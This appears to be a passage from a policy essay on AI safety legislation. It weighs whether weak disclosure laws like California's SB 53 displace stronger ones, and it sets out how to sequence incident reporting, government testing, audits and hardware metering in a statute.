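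The last of these benefits is uncertain. Psychologists have studied a related effect called the foot in the door, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. A 1983 review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, including some experiments that showed the opposite effect. California's experience also weakens the argument about exposing dangers, because the public learned of the Hugging Face attack from the companies' own announcements and not through SB 53.

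One argument against weak laws is that they take time advocates could spend on stronger ones, which matters more if superintelligent AI may arrive soon. An organization can issue a statement supporting SB 53 in an afternoon, but one that spends a year drafting and lobbying for it may have to abandon another campaign. Supporting modest disclosure rules while calling for a worldwide ban can also confuse the public about how serious an organization thinks the danger is.

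Opponents of weak laws can point to regulation fatigue, in which legislators ask why they need new rules when they already have some. Even light rules can slow useful technology. Some companies also say that regulation would interfere with their own, better safeguards. This is hard to believe of a disclosure law that lets companies write their own frameworks, although Anthropic did respond to SB 53 by publishing a thinner framework alongside its voluntary policy.

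Whether to pass a weak law now depends largely on how much stronger the alternative is and how likely it was to pass. Suppose a weak law reduces risk by 1 unit and a strong law by 10, and the strong law has a 30 percent chance of passing if legislators reject the weak one. Rejecting the weak law then reduces risk by an expected 3 units. Passing it guarantees 1 unit and leaves some chance of the other 9, so passing it is better unless that cuts the strong law's chance below about 22 percent.

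| Strong law's benefit (weak law = 1) | Its chance without the weak law | The weak law does net harm if that chance falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 30% | 22% |
| 10 units | 10% | Never, even if it falls to zero |
| 100 units | 30% | 29% |

People who agree on how much weak laws displace stronger ones can still disagree about SB 53. Someone who thinks that only a very strong law would prevent a catastrophe should worry about even a small loss of support for one. But if a strong law had little chance of passing, as was probably true of a second SB 1047 while Newsom was governor, the weak law is worth passing even if it ends the campaign for a stronger one.

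The calculation assumes that the weak law affects the strong one only by making it less likely. If a disclosure law also gives officials evidence or trains staff, the strong law could become more likely, and supporters would face no trade-off.

### How to tell displacement from independent failure

When a strong measure fails after a weak one passes, the weak one may not have caused the failure. The table compares what each explanation predicts with what has happened so far.

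| Evidence | If the weak law displaced the strong one | If the strong one failed independently | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Support falls after the weak law passes | Support was already too low | SB 1047 failed before SB 53 existed; New York's bill lost provisions after SB 53 passed |
| Reasons officials give | They say existing law is enough | They object to the cost or design | Newsom objected to SB 1047's design; Hochul used California's law as a limit |
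| Differences between states | Strong bills do worse where a weak law exists | No consistent difference | Only Illinois, which had no earlier frontier law, requires audits |
| Companies' behavior | They support the weak law and fight additions to it | They fight both, or accept both | OpenAI opposed SB 1047, then supported audits and a stronger SB 53, but also wants preemption |

None of these tests is decisive on its own. Officials may cite an existing law to excuse a decision they would have made anyway, so votes are better evidence than speeches. The most useful votes to study are those of legislators who voted for SB 1047 in 2024. If many of them later opposed a bill mandating audits, even though the evidence of danger had grown and the bill's cost had not, SB 53 would be a likely reason. If they still supported the bill and a governor vetoed it over its cost, its failure would appear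 unrelated to SB 53.

Researchers could also run the carbon-tax experiment on legislators. They would ask one group whether it supports mandatory audits, and ask another the same question after describing a disclosure law like SB 53. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 60 to 50 percent, they would need about 770 responses across the two groups, or roughly a tenth of all state legislators in the United States. A third group could also read that the disclosure law failed to cover the Hugging Face attack, to test whether knowing a weak law's limits restores support for a stronger one. The survey would take months instead of years, but legislators' answers might not match their votes on a real bill, when they would also face lobbying.

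California may soon provide a better test. Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, leaves office in January 2027 and could not veto a stronger bill after that. If legislators then propose adding audits to SB 53, researchers could compare the vote with the 2024 vote on SB 1047. They could also compare California's progress with that of states such as Michigan and Massachusetts, if those states still have no frontier law. These comparisons would be most informative if Congress has not preempted state laws by then and no new disaster has shifted opinion in all the states at once.

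## Writing quick measures that lead to slower ones

Legislators who worry that a quick law will displace a stronger one can put both in the same statute, as Illinois did with incident reporting and audits. They then have to do the work in the right order, called the build order. Some duties can't function until someone has produced a method, an institution or a definition, which can take years. Work on the slowest part therefore has to start first, even though it will finish last. Khan reads OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law as a sequence with unstated prerequisites, although it looks like a list of obligations.

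### What depends on what

| Duty | What it needs first | What that needs in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A definition and an office that can respond | Staff who understand the reports |
| Comparable evaluations | Agreed measurements | Researchers with access to models |
| Government testing before release | Agreed measurements, evaluators, secure computers | Money, hiring powers, security clearances |
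| Audits | Auditing standards and qualified assessors | Frameworks specific enough to check |
| A ban on government use of unevaluated models | A recognized evaluation | Agreed measurements |

Without agreed measurements, two developers can both report a low risk of loss of control after running completely different tests. Khan calls the measurement of recursive self-improvement the "keystone dependency" of OpenAI's blueprint and writes that evaluations, transparency reports, thresholds and audits all presuppose it. Audits depend on it less than Khan claims, because they mostly check whether a company kept its promises. But evaluations do presuppose it, so a legislature can't speed up testing just by choosing an earlier start date.

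The federal government could impose the ban in the last row without new authority, because it controls its own purchases and can refuse to buy unevaluated models. But the ban has to wait for a recognized evaluation that the government can require, and developing one is slow.

Government testing also requires giving the government's evaluators access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. The evaluators work in the Commerce Department, but the agencies that hold this information are mostly outside it. Khan warns that arranging the clearances and channels to share the information may be harder than gathering it.

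Sometimes an existing institution can take on the work. California requires developers to send quarterly summaries of internal risk to its Office of Emergency Services, which explains the duty on the web page of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Using an office that already handled emergencies probably helped the state meet its 94-day deadline, though its response procedures took longer.

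### Clauses that link early duties to later ones

Legislators can tie a quick measure to a later one in several ways, which differ most importantly in what happens if nobody acts after the law passes.

With phased start dates, the stronger duty begins unless somebody stops it. Illinois's audits will start in January 2028 without another vote. The draft SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would start with emergency powers and add most other duties later. But opponents have years to move a distant date, and they need only a one-line amendment to do it, as the European Union's postponement of its high-risk rules showed. A later duty can also disappear during negotiations, as SB 53's audit duty did.

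Delegated power lets an agency update a definition without a new statute. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates this with SB 1047, a vetoed bill that covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. Legislators had probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups, and if SB 1047 had become law, they would have needed a new bill to lower it.

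But an agency can leave a delegated power unused. As of July 2026, the European Commission had not used its power to change the EU compute threshold. A statute could reduce this problem by requiring the agency to either change the threshold each year or publish its reasons for keeping it. Legislators can also delegate the wrong decision. Winter and Bullock point out that the AI Act lets officials decide which models pose systemic risk but doesn't let them shift the law's focus from models to companies.

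An automatic review is weaker still, because it normally produces only a recommendation. SB 53 requires an annual review, but only of the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed its first serious test in July 2026.

California Governor Newsom ordered a broader review on 18 September 2026. Two months later, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended state baseline standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and authority to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not law, and the next governor and legislature can ignore them.

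Promising money for a duty helps only if the statute provides the money. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 53 created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research and safety testing, but only "upon appropriation." Legislators could vote for the cluster without ever funding it. A fee on developers is safer because it doesn't depend on each year's budget, although a legislature can still divert the proceeds.

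A trigger activates a stronger duty when a specified condition is met. Under OpenAI's blueprint, for example, compulsory testing would begin "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity." The blueprint doesn't say who decides when that is, so an administration that disliked testing could prevent it indefinitely by keeping CAISI small. Setting a date by which testing must begin regardless would solve this.

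A trigger can also depend on danger. A law could require outside inspections of test environments once developers had reported two cases in a year of a model breaking into someone else's systems. Developers would then have a reason not to report the second case, so a trigger like this needs a source of evidence besides self-reporting.

Delayed preemption would keep state laws in force until the federal system works. No federal AI bill appears to provide for this. OpenAI's blueprint comes closest, but its wording is ambiguous. The Great American AI Act draft instead set a fixed three-year period of preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), which would run whether or not the federal system was ready.

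Winter and Bullock argue that Congress should decide on a federal approach before it preempts state law. They note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would be unlikely to reverse a premature preemption or to follow it soon with real federal rules. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, which had been cut from ten years to five and would have blocked state laws without setting federal rules in their place.

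### Building capacity before rules

Winter and Bullock's larger argument is that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well. They call this strategy "radical optionality." It rests on four assumptions:

- AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years;
- nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it;
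- a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight;
- building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years.

If all four are true, waiting for clear evidence of danger means hiring too late. Writing detailed rules now is also risky, because legislators may guess wrong and the rules may be hard to remove. Winter and Bullock's example is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

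They would start with reporting duties, whistleblower protection, better pay and faster hiring for government experts, and a permanent legal basis for CAISI. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency. Audits would follow once disclosure and reporting worked. They leave out broader emergency powers because they think a government could too easily use such powers against its critics.

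The essay answers four objections: that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them, that flexible rules bypass voters, that governments may abuse their capacity, and that private governance is enough. It does not address the opposite worry, that officials may build the capacity and never use it. A reader commenting on Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the essay, called deciding when to use that capacity "the harder problem."

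The value of evaluators depends heavily on whether officials act on their advice. Suppose a government spends $1 billion over ten years on evaluators, and there is a 5 percent chance that they could help avert a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If officials would certainly act on the advice, the expected benefit is $50 billion. If they would act only one time in ten, it falls to $5 billion. That still exceeds the cost of the evaluators, so the objection doesn't defeat the case for capacity. But a clause that raised the chance of action from one in ten to one in two would add $20 billion of expected benefit for little more than the cost of drafting it.

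Advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, have made a similar point without the numbers. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), they wrote that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They wanted compulsory audits and standards set by the government.

Winter and Bullock also argued in April that their program was more realistic than stricter ones. They gave a treaty banning frontier development and a moratorium on data centers as examples of unrealistic policies, and both still look remote. But members of Congress have since proposed three bills that would let officials block dangerous models, so legislators no longer have to choose between building capacity and creating duties. The argument is probably most useful now for deciding what to fund first. The "if-then" rules that Winter and Bullock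 suggested would supply the missing duty to act.

### California's auditors

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two laws California has already passed to try to increase the supply of AI auditors, though neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organizations, with the approval criteria due by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. A developer that volunteers for an assessment under SB 813 can cite it if someone later sues over harm, but a court doesn't have to treat it as conclusive.

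Illinois, by contrast, required audits before it had auditors. California's sequence is easier on developers, but approved organizations may find few clients until the state makes verification compulsory, as the November recommendations propose. If the legislature made it compulsory in 2027, the duty would normally start in January 2028. Organizations would have eight months after the criteria to apply and prepare, and the duty would start a year before the register of auditors exists. Newsom has told agencies to implement both laws faster, which would help.

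The Carnegie report by Ziosi and co-authors, meant to guide the implementation of SB 53, stresses decisions California must make early, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed safety frameworks should be. It also says California will need a response to recursive self-improvement.

The level of detail in the frameworks matters most for building later measures on earlier ones, because future auditors won't be able to check vague promises. SB 53 gives officials little power to demand detail, but they could publish a model framework in 2027 and publicly name the developers whose frameworks fall short of it.

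The report's contributors illustrate how scarce the experts are. Since working on it, one has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

### An invented statute

Suppose a federal statute with five dates in it became law on 1 January 2027. Most of its parts resemble measures that governments have adopted or proposed.

| Date | What happens | What must be finished first | What the statute says if it is late |
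|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 (month 3) | Disclosure begins | A list of required contents and a place to file | Developers file what they already publish for California |
| 1 July 2027 (month 6) | Incident reporting begins | An office with staff on call and a procedure for urgent cases | The duty starts anyway, and reports go to the existing federal cybersecurity agency |
| 1 July 2028 (month 18) | Government testing begins | Test methods, containment rules, evaluators and secure computers | Evaluators use the methods that are ready, and the riskiest models wait |
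| 1 January 2029 (month 24) | Audits begin | Auditing standards and enough qualified auditors | Government assessors carry out the first round |
| 1 January 2030 (month 36) | Officials review a hardware program funded since 2027 | A prototype chip meter and a report on attempts to tamper with it | The program gets one more year, and officials publish the reason |

Testing has the tightest schedule. If hiring staff and setting up secure computers took six months, developing methods took nine, and trial runs on existing models took three, the work would use all 18 months. If the evaluators had to wait for the next regular federal budget, which starts on 1 October 2027, testing would slip to April 2029. The statute should therefore fund the first year itself.

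The audit schedule has a little more slack. If standards take 12 months to write, auditors take six to qualify and developers take three to sign contracts, preparation would finish in October 2028, three months early.

These dates are possible only if several teams work in parallel. A single team that set up disclosure, incident reporting, testing and audits one after another would need 45 months, with testing beginning in January 2029 and audits in October 2030. Starting everything at once would strain a single new agency, so Congress could give testing to CAISI, auditing standards to an office staffed by experienced examiners, and the hardware program to a research agency.

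The early duties can also make the later ones easier. By July 2028, evaluators could use a year of incident reports to decide which failures to test for. By January 2029, developers would have been publishing frameworks under the federal rules for 21 months, and auditors could examine six months of records from government testing. This works only if the disclosure rules of April 2027 already require promises that an auditor can check.

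The hardware program has to start in 2027 because it will take years to produce anything a regulator can use. By the CNAS estimate, a secure meter would be ready between July 2028 and January 2031. If every month in that range were equally likely, there would be a 60 percent chance of having one by the review. Officials should therefore be able to extend the project if it is promising, end it, or propose a metering rule. If Congress waited to fund the program until audits began, widespread metering would be delayed by two years, to between July 2034 and January 2037.

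The statute would also need a rule for state laws. Congress could keep each state duty in force until the Commerce Department's inspector general certified that the matching federal duty had worked for a full year. Illinois's audits would then continue until at least January 2030, or indefinitely if federal audits never worked. Companies that wanted a single national rule would have a strong reason to lobby for funding for the evaluators and auditors.
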